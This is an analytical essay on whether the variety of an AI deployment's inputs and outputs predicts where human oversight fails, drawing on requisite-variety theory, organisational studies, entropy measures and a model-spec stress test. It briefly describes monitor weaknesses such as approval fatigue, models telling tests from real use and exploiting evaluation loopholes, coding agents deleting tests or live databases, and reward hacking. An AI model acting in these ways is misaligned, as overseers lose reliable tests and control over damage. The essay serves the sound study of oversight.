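# Does the variability of an AI system's inputs and outputs predict where oversight of it fails?

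## What the claim says and what overseeing an AI system involves

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the work people do to keep the system doing what they want. They specify what it should do, evaluate it before use, and monitor it while it runs. How hard this work is depends partly on the deployment, meaning one AI system in one setting, with its own users, data, tools and permissions. Some deployments receive a narrow, repetitive stream of inputs and return a few kinds of output, while others receive almost any input and can respond in almost any way. Several regulators and researchers suspect that the more varied deployments are harder to oversee. If they are right, the variety of a system's inputs and outputs should help predict where oversight will fail.

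An accounts department might use a program that reads scanned invoices and returns the total due on each. A retailer might have a chatbot that answers customers' questions on any topic in free text. A software company might use a coding agent. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through tools instead of giving a single answer, and this one edits the company's code and has access to live systems, the servers and databases that customers are currently using. The invoice reader is probably the easiest of the three to oversee and the coding agent the hardest, as most people would guess. It is much less clear that variety is the reason, because the deployments differ in other ways too. For example, the coding agent can do more damage, and a clerk can check an invoice total in seconds.

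### A version that could be false

The hypothesis is that, across deployments, greater variability goes with more frequent or longer-lasting failures of oversight.

A failure of oversight is different from a mistake by the system. If the invoice reader turns 1,000 euros into 10,000 and a clerk stops the payment, the system has erred but oversight has worked. If the money goes out and nobody notices until the annual audit, oversight has failed for months. The frequency of failures also has to be measured as a rate, by dividing incidents by exposure (the amount of use, such as sessions or actions). A chatbot that holds a million conversations will have more incidents than a program that reads a thousand invoices, even if its overseers are just as good.

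To test the hypothesis, someone could rank several hundred deployments by variability, count oversight failures per thousand actions, and record how long each failure went unnoticed. If the varied deployments do no worse than the uniform ones, the hypothesis is false. This could happen, since people watch a coding agent because it makes them nervous, and they may stop checking an invoice reader after the first quiet month. The "or" in the hypothesis leaves it unclear whether the claim holds if varied deployments fail more often but their failures are caught sooner, so anyone testing it should decide that beforehand. No study seems to have made this comparison. Existing evidence bears on one job of oversight at a time, or on one part of variability.

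Variability has three parts. Input breadth is how many different kinds of request, data and surrounding conditions a deployment meets, and how evenly they occur. Output breadth is how many different answers or actions are open to the system. Unpredictability is how hard it is for an overseer to anticipate the next inputs and outputs from past ones. The three often rise together, but they don't have to. A spam filter accepts any email but has only two possible outputs. A program that writes a birthday verse needs only a name and an age, yet it can produce countless verses. A tax office's help line gets hundreds of kinds of question, but the mix is much the same every spring, so its staff can predict it fairly well. The invoice reader is narrow, but it can run for three years on familiar layouts and then receive a new one without warning.

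Some unpredictability comes from the people using a system and some from the system. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, use the term "user entropy" for differences in how people phrase questions, adapt their workflows and interpret outputs. They distinguish this from the model's randomness, which can produce different answers to the same prompt, and argue that the two compound each other. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cite this randomness as one reason why tests before release cannot establish how a system will behave afterwards.

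Unpredictability is the difficult part of the definition because it depends on the overseer as well as the system. If people call a deployment unpredictable because it surprised them, and that surprise was itself the oversight failure, then unpredictability and failure correlate by definition, and the correlation is not evidence for the claim. A fair test has to measure unpredictability before the failures occur.

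### The three jobs, and how each one fails

*Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides the work differently, into auditing before deployment, monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Investigation can be counted as part of monitoring here, since it bears on the hypothesis mainly by ending long-running failures. The list omits specifying, but a tester or a monitor needs some statement of what the system should do to compare its behaviour with. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) records both a broad sense of "oversight", which covers everything from design to review after the fact, and a narrower, more common sense, which covers only the people watching a system at run time.

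**Specifying** fails when the instructions omit the case that arises. "Return the total" is a good instruction for the invoice reader until somebody scans a credit note, where the supplier owes the money. One more line in the instructions fixes this. The retailer's instructions to its chatbot may cover refunds, deliveries and tone of voice, but not whether a cleaning product is safe to use near a newborn. Another line would cover that question, but the next customer will ask something else. In slides on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives open-ended inputs and outputs as one reason the scope of a medical product's intended use is hard to define.

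With the coding agent, the gap is in which actions are allowed. An engineer who types "make the failing tests pass" has not said whether the agent may delete the tests or restart a live database while doing so. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents appeal to people largely because they need to specify less. They also hold that nobody can list every sequence of actions that a system designed to be flexible might take.

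**Evaluating** fails when the test misses a behaviour that later turns up in use. For the invoice reader, an evaluator can run a thousand old invoices and compare the results with the amounts the company really owed. The test will still miss an error if all thousand came from domestic suppliers and the first foreign invoice uses a comma instead of a decimal point. For the chatbot, two members of staff may disagree about whether a reply was good, and the chatbot may reply differently tomorrow. For the coding agent, it is sensible to test on a copy of the live systems, where mistakes do no harm, but the copy will lack some of the original's oddities. Testing the agent also costs more. Mitchell and colleagues say that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour is so expensive that most deployers can't afford reliable coverage (the share of the situations met in use that an evaluation represents).

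Many companies oversee their AI systems poorly, but the variability of inputs and outputs may not be the cause. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from real business tasks, includes a survey of 27 companies with AI products. About 63% had low confidence that a model update had improved their product, about 26% had no explicit evaluation criteria, and about 70% left testing to developers as a side task. The survey figures don't separate narrow products from broad ones, and some of the weakness may be due to neglect, since testing was so often a side task.

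**Monitoring** means having a person or program examine a running system's behaviour and flag problems. A monitor is useless if it flags nothing, and nearly as useless if it flags so much that people stop reading. For the invoice reader, a simple rule might hold back any total far outside a supplier's usual range, but it would miss a small misreading within that range. For the chatbot, a common monitor is a keyword filter, and Schwartz and Waters describe how one can fail both ways. A filter for "self-harm" flags a public health campaign just as it flags a message from a person in crisis, and it misses harmful messages that use other words.

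The coding agent's monitor is often its user, who has to approve actions as the agent proposes them. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users click through a long run of requests without attending to them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) traces variation in a coding-agent deployment to the wording of the task, the existing code, the system prompt (the standing instructions), the configuration of the sandbox that confines the agent, and the random sampling inside the model. The oversight varies too, because deadlines produce terse prompts and hasty approvals, and the monitor's risk score varies in precision and timing. A count of the agent's inputs and outputs would therefore leave out some of the deployment's variability, because it lies in the oversight.

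### Why general-purpose systems raised the question

For a long time, most of the AI systems that worried regulators were more like the invoice reader than the chatbot. *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general-purpose AI*, a Brookings commentary from January 2024, uses the standard example of a lending model. The model takes fixed fields about an applicant and predicts whether the applicant will repay, and it would not be used for an unrelated task such as drafting emails. Methods for auditing such models had advanced quickly, and they relied on knowing in advance what the model would be used for.

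*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains how knowing a system's task helps an evaluator. Developers train a task-specific system on some examples with known answers and hold others back, and the evaluator scores the system on the ones it has not seen. The evaluation's target is self-evident because the system has one job. The evaluator can scope the test properly because they can say which inputs belong to the task, and another evaluator with the same inputs and metrics can reproduce the result. These properties match the parts of variability fairly well. Scoping gets harder as input breadth grows, a single target gets harder to state as acceptable outputs multiply, and results get harder to reproduce when a system answers differently from run to run.

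A general-purpose system has no such target. Developers train a language model to predict missing or following words, which no customer wants for its own sake. Evaluators therefore test general capabilities such as reasoning, usually with sets of questions, but Wang and colleagues consider the link between scores on these tests and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". Later adjustments to the model or its prompts can also change its behaviour, even on what looks like the same task.

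In *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, Doshi-Velez and Glassman argue that although images vary endlessly, one can usually describe those likely to appear in a particular setting and flag the ones that don't belong. When a digit-recognition system moves to a new country, its owners can collect some digits there and test it on them. Much the same is true of the invoice reader. They do not believe anyone can do this for all the documents a language model may have to summarise. Because of this "large surface" of inputs and outputs, good results before deployment provide much less reassurance, though bad results are still a reason for doubt.

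The FDA now makes a similar point in a discussion paper from August 2026, as reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The agency says that evaluators have traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but that the range for generative devices may be too large for this to be practical. It is considering a model closer to the way medicine examines and licenses clinicians.

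These are good arguments, but they support the hypothesis less directly than they seem to. Wang and colleagues sort systems mainly by how developers trained them, so a general-purpose model fine-tuned for one prediction task still counts as general-purpose, whereas the hypothesis is about deployments. An accounts department could run its invoice reader on the same model that powers the retailer's chatbot, and the reader would still have a fixed target and old invoices to test against. The FDA's proposal also focuses on deployment, since the agency would evaluate the finished device as configured for use and not the underlying model alone.

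Doshi-Velez and Glassman are also pessimistic because the user's own goals and values often decide what counts as a correct answer. This problem has more to do with checkability (how easily and reliably someone can tell whether an output is right) than with variety, and checkability is a rival predictor of where oversight fails. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attribute the recent decline in reliable safety testing to models that more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model could do that in a fairly narrow deployment, so breadth is not the only thing that has made testing harder.

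### What "predicts" could mean

In its weakest sense, "predicts" means that deployments with more varied inputs and outputs have more oversight failures, for whatever reason. A stronger reading is that variability causes the failures, so an organisation that narrowed a deployment and changed nothing else would have fewer of them. A practical reading is that overseers can use variability as a warning sign to decide where to look first.

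Inferring cause from correlation is especially risky here because people choose how narrow to make their systems. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, of whom 86 described agents in production or pilot use. Of the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Organisations had deliberately given up capability to keep control, and interviewees described releasing agents first to their own staff, where errors matter less and supervisors are closer.

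If narrow deployments turn out to have fewer oversight failures, the narrowness might be the cause, but it might equally be that cautious teams build narrow systems and also test them better, or that a person was checking every few steps. The bias can also run the other way if a company narrows a system because it has already failed, which would give narrow deployments the worse records. Pan and colleagues did not set out to compare failure rates, and they concentrated on successful deployments, so we can't use their figures to tell which explanation is right. An experiment could come closer by running the same system with the same overseers on a narrow and a wide stream of work and counting what the overseers miss.

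Variability can be a useful warning sign even if it doesn't cause oversight to fail. A regulator with enough staff to inspect only fifty of a thousand deployments needs a good ranking of them, and can work out the explanation later. The ranking has to use a measure that is available before anything goes wrong and that improves on the obvious questions, such as how much damage the system could do and whether anyone can check its work. If variability adds no information beyond the answers to those questions, it won't help the regulator choose the fifty, even if it correlates strongly with failure.

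## Why variety should make supervision harder, and how variety is measured

In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave mathematical form to the idea that varied things are harder to control than uniform ones. His law of requisite variety applies to regulators, meaning anything that tries to keep something else within acceptable limits, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Whoever oversees an AI system is a regulator in this sense. The law sets a limit on how well a regulator can do, given how many different disturbances it meets and how many different responses it has.

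### Eight disturbances and two responses

A dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and should always rest at 0. Each morning an attendant sees which position a passer-by has left it in, and can either leave it alone or turn it back one notch. The best policy is to leave the even positions alone and turn the odd ones back. Positions 0 and 1 then end at 0, 2 and 3 at 2, 4 and 5 at 4, and 6 and 7 at 6, so there are still four possible outcomes. If the attendant had eight responses, turning the dial back by anything from zero to seven notches, they could return it to 0 every time.

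No better policy exists with two responses. Each response moves different starting positions to different final positions, so two responses can bring at most two starting positions to the same final position. Eight starting positions therefore lead to at least four final positions. In general, the number of outcomes can't be less than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

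Logarithms turn that division into a subtraction. Eight disturbances are 3 bits of variety (2³ = 8) and two responses are 1 bit, which leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a paper on AI agents, gives the law in this form as V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R). V(E) is the logarithm of the number of states the environment can be in, V(R) is the same for the regulator, and V(E′) is the variety left in the outcomes.

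### The same law with probabilities

A plain count gives the same weight to a position the dial reaches once a year as to one it reaches every day. Shannon entropy, written H, corrects for this by summing −p log₂ p over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. Eight equally likely positions have an entropy of 3 bits, and a dial that nearly always sits in the same place has an entropy close to zero. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X after learning Y.

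Let D be the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome. The law's one assumption is that once the response is known, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance (H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R)). The dial satisfies this assumption. The derivation then takes three steps.

H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R), because both sides equal the joint uncertainty about D and R.

H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R), by the assumption.

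H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E), because knowing the response can't make the outcome more uncertain on average.

Putting the first and last expressions together and rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

If a fixed rule determines the response from the disturbance, H(R|D) is zero and the inequality simplifies to H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

The bracket, the most useful part for oversight, is the amount of information the response carries about the disturbance. This can be much smaller than the range of responses available. A user who approves every action a coding agent proposes has a reject button, but H(R) is zero, so the bracket is zero. If the user decides by tossing a coin, H(R) is 1 bit, but H(R|D) is also 1 bit, so the bracket is still zero. The approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe moves a user towards approving everything. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* adds that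 regulation fails if corrective information can't reach and leave the regulator fast enough, even when the regulator has a good rule and enough power to act on it. A reviewer who can read fifty of an agent's five thousand actions a day is in roughly that position.

Writers on AI disagree about what counts as the regulator. In *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022) treat the AI system as the regulator, and argue that a system with too little variety in its outputs will struggle to achieve precise results in a varied environment. If the overseer is the regulator, though, the AI system's behaviour is the disturbance. These readings can both be true. If they are, the retailer's chatbot needs varied replies to serve varied customers, and its overseers have to cope with that variety. Some of the difficulty of overseeing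 a broad deployment would then come from the same variety that makes it useful.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) list requisite variety as one of four conditions for an overseer to be in control. The others are being able to set goals, having a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and having parts whose goals agree well enough. They count both how often and how forcefully someone can intervene as part of variety. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) uses the law of requisite variety to argue against companies relying on a single audit to oversee agents, since an audit acts once while the agents keep producing new behaviour. Janssen calls this an application of the law, not a proof. That caution is appropriate because Janssen counts neither the disturbances nor the responses.

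### When one response handles many cases

If the attendant has a reset button that returns the dial to 0 from any position, one response produces the same outcome for all eight disturbances. This doesn't contradict the law, because the law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response, and here they don't.

Halting a coding agent is like pressing the reset button, because it works about equally well whether the agent was about to delete a database, email out the customer list or spend the month's computing budget. Ashby allowed for such cases by lowering the floor by a further log k when up to k different disturbances can share an outcome under the same response. For the reset button, k is 8 and log k is 3 bits, so the floor falls to zero or below and the law no longer restricts the attendant.

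The law can also be extended to include buffering, which means absorbing disturbances passively. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014), which applies the law to biology, gives a version with four terms: the variety of disturbances, the variety of actions, the lack of knowledge about which action fits, and the buffer. A retailer with healthy margins, for example, can absorb small mistaken refunds, whatever caused them.

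People often quote the law in a stronger form, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference article, notes that this version omits the constant for buffering and "does not hold in general". *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) traces the problem to how disturbances are counted, saying that the law depends heavily on the method of counting and applies to a real case only when that method suits it.

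Later theorists have tried to correct how variety is counted. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) notes that a regulator that can respond at a large scale needs only a coarse description of large-scale disturbances. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) drops the requirement that every part of a system have a distinct response to every state of its environment. Each part has to distinguish only the states that need a distinct response from it. On that view, ten thousand wordings of the same refund question count as one disturbance for the chatbot's overseers, because they all need the same response.

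Halting the agent doesn't entirely remove the problem. A halted agent does no work, so its overseer has to halt it only when necessary, and recognising those occasions may require knowing thousands of harmful patterns. The overseer needs only two responses, but choosing between them can still be hard. The law measures how much information a response carries but doesn't measure how hard that information is to extract. It gives a reason to expect trouble where many situations need different handling, and a much weaker reason where one easy response is safe in most of them.

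### Many exceptions, but solvable ones

The organisational sociologist Charles Perrow drew a similar distinction, without the mathematics, in the *American Sociological Review* in 1967. He proposed that two features of work vary independently. One is the number of exceptions, cases that the usual procedure doesn't cover. The other is whether workers can resolve an exception by a logical, analytic search or have to rely on something less explicit, such as experience or feel. Combining the two gives four types of work. The AI deployments in the table are illustrations, mostly taken from the examples above.

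| | Analysable problems | Unanalysable problems |
|---|---|---|
| **Few exceptions** | Routine: the invoice reader | Craft: a program that writes birthday verses |
| **Many exceptions** | Engineering: a tax office's help line | Nonroutine: the retailer's open-ended chatbot |

The two mixed cells bear most directly on the hypothesis. The help line gets hundreds of kinds of question, but most can be answered from the tax code, so a supervisor can usually check an answer by looking up the rule. Such work should stay manageable however many exceptions arise, because a supervisor with a reliable method doesn't need a complete list of cases. On Perrow's scheme, then, variability isn't enough to make work hard to control. It doesn't seem to be necessary either, since the verse program's only inputs are a name and an age, and there is still no procedure for deciding which of two verses is better.

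Analysability is similar to checkability, but Perrow was concerned with how a worker finds an answer, not with how somebody else confirms it. Finding the two large prime factors of a big number can be extremely difficult, while confirming them takes one multiplication. If the two properties differ for AI systems, an overseer will usually care more about checkability. Perrow's scheme also compares organisations by their type of work and doesn't count their failures, so it provides a prediction to test but no evidence for it.

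### How supervisors have coped with varied work

Van de Ven and Delbecq (1974), in *A Task Contingent Model Of Work-Unit Structure*, tested whether the difficulty and variability of a work unit's tasks predict how the unit is structured. They studied 120 units in a large government employment-security agency and divided unit structures into three modes: systematised, service and group. Units at six levels of structure differed in task difficulty and variability, and they fell into the predicted combinations of the two.

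This is decent evidence that managers organise varied work differently, at least within one agency, but it doesn't show that they supervise it badly. If managers adapt the structure well, a study of failure rates might find no difference between varied and uniform units. Companies deploying AI may have had less time to adapt than a government agency had, so the older result could understate the problem for them, though this is a guess.

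*Control* (Eisenhardt, 1985) draws on earlier work by the management scholar William Ouchi to set out how supervisors can adapt their methods to the task. They can control behaviour, by watching what people do, or control outcomes, by judging what they produce. Watching works if the supervisor knows which steps lead to a good result (a "programmable" task), and judging works if the result is easy to measure. The supervisor can choose either method if both conditions hold, but if neither does, the organisation has to rely on recruiting and training people who share its aims.

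Eisenhardt added economists' concerns about cost and risk to this. Supervisors can buy more information about behaviour, for instance by hiring extra managers or improving reporting. Controlling outcomes also costs money, because it makes employees' pay depend on luck and they want compensation for that risk. Controlling behaviour therefore becomes more attractive as the business becomes more uncertain.

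The test covered salespeople in small shops at a shopping centre near San Francisco, where 54 of 95 shops gave usable answers. Eisenhardt counted a salary or hourly wage as control of behaviour and commission as control of outcomes. Programmability was the strongest predictor of which one a shop used. Shops were more likely to pay commission when their staff gave more service, which made the job harder to write down as a routine. How closely managers could observe staff and the cost of running a commission scheme also mattered, and business uncertainty mattered least. A formula combining the four factors classified 83% of the shops correctly, while guessing that every shop paid a salary would have been right for 61%. The 83% probably slightly overstates the formula's accuracy, because Eisenhardt tested it on the same shops used to fit it.

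For a coding agent, controlling behaviour would mean approving each command, and controlling outcomes would mean testing the finished code. The shop findings suggest that people overseeing varied work will move towards judging results. Shop managers could do this because sales are easy to add up, however varied the conversations that led to them. An overseer of AI may have no such figure, or may get it only after the agent has deleted the live database. Eisenhardt's factors can also conflict. Work that nobody can reduce to steps favours control of outcomes, while results that depend heavily on luck favour control of behaviour. A deployment with both features would be hard to oversee either way. Like the work-unit study, this one recorded which kind of control managers chose, not how often it failed.

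### Counting the kinds of request

Testing the hypothesis requires measuring variety numerically. The natural way to start is to sort a log of requests into kinds, calculate each kind's share of the total, and apply the entropy formula to those shares. Cody and colleagues define variety this way.

Entropy in bits is easier to picture when converted into an effective number of kinds, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy. Four equally common kinds have an entropy of 2 bits and an effective number of 4. If one kind makes up 97% of the traffic and three others make up 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits and the effective number is about 1.2. A plain count would give 4 in both cases. The effective number is a better measure of input breadth because breadth includes how evenly the traffic is spread across kinds.

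The weakness of entropy is that rare events barely affect it. Adding a new kind of request that makes up one in ten thousand raises the effective number of kinds by at most about 0.1%. That request may matter more to the overseer than everything else in the log if, for example, it comes from a customer describing symptoms of poisoning.

A second measure, the Good-Turing estimate, gives the share of future traffic that will belong to kinds not yet seen. It is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

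Suppose two deployments each have a log of 10,000 requests. In the first, 12 kinds of request appear exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next request is of a kind not in the log is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. In the second, 1,800 kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is 18%. Over the next 10,000 requests, the first overseer should expect about 12 requests of kinds not in the log, and the second about 1,800.

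A log of requests can be used to estimate how often the next request will be of a kind the log doesn't contain. Suppose we remove one request from the log at random. Its kind will be missing from the rest of the log only if it appeared exactly once, so the chance of this is the number of kinds that appeared once divided by the total number of requests. The next real request should be of a new kind about as often, provided it comes from the same source as the others.

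The proviso matters because the invoice reader that runs for three years on familiar layouts would have a Good-Turing estimate near zero the day before a supplier changes its form. The estimate also assumes that requests are roughly independent, which they won't be after a product recall. It is based on only 12 kinds seen once, and another sample of the same size could easily have had 7 or 18. It covers how much of the traffic will be new, but not how badly the system will handle it or how large a test would have to be to bound its failure rate.

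Even so, it is useful to have both measures, because they can give different results. The tax office's help line would score high on entropy and low on Good-Turing, since it gets many kinds of question but nearly all of them have come up before, so an overseer can prepare for them. A deployment that scores low on entropy but fairly high on Good-Turing handles mostly familiar requests, along with many unusual ones, each rare. It might be more dangerous than it looks, because people stop paying attention.

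### Measuring the outputs

The same entropy formula works for outputs once the replies or actions are sorted into kinds. Part of the output entropy arises because different questions call for different answers, and the rest is the spread that remains when the input stays fixed. With X for the input and Y for the output, H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X), where I(X;Y) is the information that the output carries about the input and H(Y|X) is the remaining spread.

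To estimate the spread, an evaluator sends the same input many times and groups the answers. If all twenty runs give the same answer, the spread is zero. If ten runs give one answer, five give another and five a third, the spread is 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 effective answers. An invoice reader should have almost no spread, because an invoice has one correct total. The verse program is meant to have some spread. So high spread is a warning only where the task has a single right answer, or where the answers differ in a way the user cares about.

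Logs can understate the variety of a system's possible outputs because they record only the actions it has taken, not the others open to it. In the logs, a coding agent that has permission to delete the live database but has never done so looks the same as an agent without that permission. An overseer therefore has to count permissions as well as past actions. The number of possible sequences of actions grows very quickly with their length (ten tools used in ten steps allow ten billion), although an agent will use only a tiny fraction of them in practice.

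### Asking for a rating

Often no log is available, because the system isn't running yet or the company won't share its records. An expert or another AI model can instead rate how varied the work is.

The largest exercise of this kind, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), was designed for a different purpose, to identify which jobs suit reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. A language model screened 17,951 tasks from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and excluded those that need a physical body. It then scored the remaining 10,045 from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, including how easily someone can verify the work, how many decisions it takes in sequence, and how often and how specifically the worker gets feedback.

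One of the eight is task variability, on which a higher score means less variety. A 1 means that every instance is unique, and a 10 means that all instances have the same structure. The average was 4.4, the lowest of the eight, so the model rated the typical desk job as fairly varied. The rating also takes account of the occupation, which suits a hypothesis about deployments. For example, drafting letters is routine for a legal secretary but much less so for a chief executive.

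Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate agents on autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Generality, roughly the range of domains in which an agent can operate, is the closest of the four to variability. Rating it separately from efficacy is helpful because a chatbot that will discuss any topic but can't act shouldn't get the same profile as an agent that can do a great deal. However, goal complexity would also capture some variety if it were measured by Shannon entropy over the goal states, which is one of the measures they suggest.

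Variability can be described without numbers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* does this for each step of a coding-agent deployment, describing whether the output is precise enough for the next step and whether it arrives in time. The method's usual assumption is that technology varies little and people vary a lot. The analysts had to override that assumption for the AI agent because its output varied as often and as widely as a person's, but at machine speed.

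Because the profiles cover the whole deployment, they show where variation accumulates. The decision to accept new code depends on the developer, the agent, the monitor and the company's policies, all of which vary. The policies also shape the other three and the code review, so a gradual loosening of policy weakens every safeguard at once. In Ashby's terms, safeguards that change together have less variety than the same number of independent ones. However, the profiles are hard to compare. The analysts worked from public documents without watching anyone at work, and they accept that other analysts could plausibly have drawn the system differently.

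### How far to trust the numbers

Every log-based measure depends on what counts as a kind. In a log of 10,000 support messages, no two worded identically, treating each wording as its own kind gives an effective number of 10,000 and a Good-Turing estimate of 100%. Treating them all as one kind, "customer message", gives an effective number of 1 and an estimate of zero. The difference between 0.12% and 18% in the earlier example could therefore reflect two very different deployments, but it could also arise if two people labelled the same deployment differently.

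Using the same labels for every deployment helps, but the ranking can still depend on which labels are chosen. A translation service receives texts on every subject, so its requests are far more varied than those to the tax office's help line when both are labelled by topic. But labelling by task may put all of the translation service's requests in one category, since each is for a translation.

The law of requisite variety suggests counting two requests as the same kind if the same handling would be right for both, whether that means the same instruction, test or monitor response. But overseers often learn that two requests needed different handling only when the system gets one of them wrong. If they redefine the kinds after each failure, deployments with more failures will end up with more kinds, and the correlation between variety and failure will be an artefact. So whoever runs the study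 has to fix the labels before looking at incidents. It would also be sensible to repeat the ranking with coarser and finer labels and trust only the comparisons that hold each time.

Ratings avoid the labelling problem but may partly measure difficulty. The variability scale that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used combines how varied the instances are with how broad the required expertise is. Sorting lost property, for example, involves very varied objects but hardly any expertise, whereas work that draws on law, medicine and accountancy might follow the same pattern every time. A single score doesn't separate the two properties, so if it predicted failures of oversight, the reason might simply be that difficult work is difficult to oversee. Eisenhardt's measure of programmability has the same flaw, since it includes how long a new salesperson takes to learn the job. The messiness score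 that METR, an AI evaluation group, gives to tasks also combines several properties.

The ratings suggest this is a real danger. Across the 10,045 tasks, the variability score had a correlation of about 0.8 with the score for decision depth and about the same with the score for feedback. One underlying factor accounted for 69% of the variation in all eight scores. Varied tasks may in fact tend to involve long chains of decisions and poor feedback. But the model gave all eight scores in one reply, so a general impression that a task is hard could have influenced them all. Two other models produced similar overall scores, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 for individual tasks. The index is therefore repeatable, but all three models could be making the same error.

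A correlation of 0.8 would make it hard to isolate the effect of variability. It means that 64% of the variation in one score is predictable from the other, so only the other 36% can be used to estimate what variability adds. If the same correlation held across deployments, a study would need nearly three times as many of them to estimate the separate effect as precisely as it could with unrelated scores. An easier approach is to find deployments where variety is high and difficulty is low, or the reverse, such as the tax office's help line and the birthday-verse program, and compare how often their overseers miss something.

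## Writing down what the system should do

People write instructions for the cases they can foresee. The invoice reader's owners forgot credit notes and fixed that by adding one line. In a broad deployment, people will keep finding cases the instructions don't cover, and the existing instructions can also conflict. Suppose a retailer tells its chatbot to answer questions frankly and also to avoid alarming customers. Both rules are sensible, but they conflict when a customer asks whether the cleaning product a toddler has just swallowed is dangerous.

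The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. Ten rules form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so whoever adds the hundredth rule is unlikely to check it against the other 99 in every situation where both might apply. In a narrow deployment, most of those pairs never cause trouble because the situations in which they would conflict don't arise, so an invoice reader could run for years on badly drafted rules. On this reasoning, broader inputs make it harder to specify what a system should do because they produce both cases that no rule covers and cases that two rules cover differently.

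### When two rules apply at once

Some AI developers publish a model specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched these documents for conflicts. They began with a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 pairs at random from the roughly 5.5 million possible and had language models write a request for each pair, such that any answer would have to give up some of one value for the other. In one request, a user who is about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

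The models also wrote versions of each request in which the user already leaned towards one of the two values, since a user with firm views is harder to answer well. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and the researchers kept about 300,000 that were reasonably distinct. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. For each value in a scenario, Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve, wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), which the researchers used to score all twelve answers. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in over 70,000.

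Those totals don't reveal much about any one document, because the four companies may want different things. The second stage of the study is more informative because it tested five OpenAI models, all of which OpenAI trains to follow the same published specification. Zhang and colleagues asked three models, one of them among the five, to judge whether each answer complied with the specification. They counted an answer as a failure if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five answers failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed least and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most.

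This result wasn't guaranteed, because five different answers from five models should make it more likely that at least one complies. When all five still fail, the most likely explanation is that the document forbids every reasonable answer or is too vague to apply. The researchers found examples of both. OpenAI's specification required models to assume that users have good intentions and also restricted dangerous information, so a model could violate it by either answering or refusing a request with a possible research use. It also required an objective point of view, which is hard to provide when a user asks whether a company should charge less in poorer regions.

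The judges had trouble interpreting the specification too. Each pair agreed on between 68% and 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, one user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. One judge thought the refusal served the user's real interests, but another pointed out that the specification lets users transform material they own. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the failure rate rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. An overseer's estimate of how often the rules break down therefore depends heavily on who interprets them.

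The study supports the idea that a wide range of requests exposes conflicts in a set of rules, even when a rich company has drafted them carefully. It doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary use, because every scenario was designed as a dilemma. All five OpenAI models still passed in 76% of scenarios drawn at random from the whole pool, which is more than one might expect. The study also didn't include a narrow deployment for comparison. An invoice reader's instructions might do just as badly if someone put as much effort into inventing awkward invoices, although its owners could reasonably object that they don't receive such invoices in practice.

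### Using a score instead of a rule

Owners who can't write down everything they want often use a score instead, such as the number of tests a program passes or the rating a customer gives. They then train the system to score highly, or have it produce many outputs and keep the best. This saves them from listing cases, but the score is only a stand-in for what they want. Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, is scoring well on the stated objective without doing what was wanted, and it can happen without ill intent.

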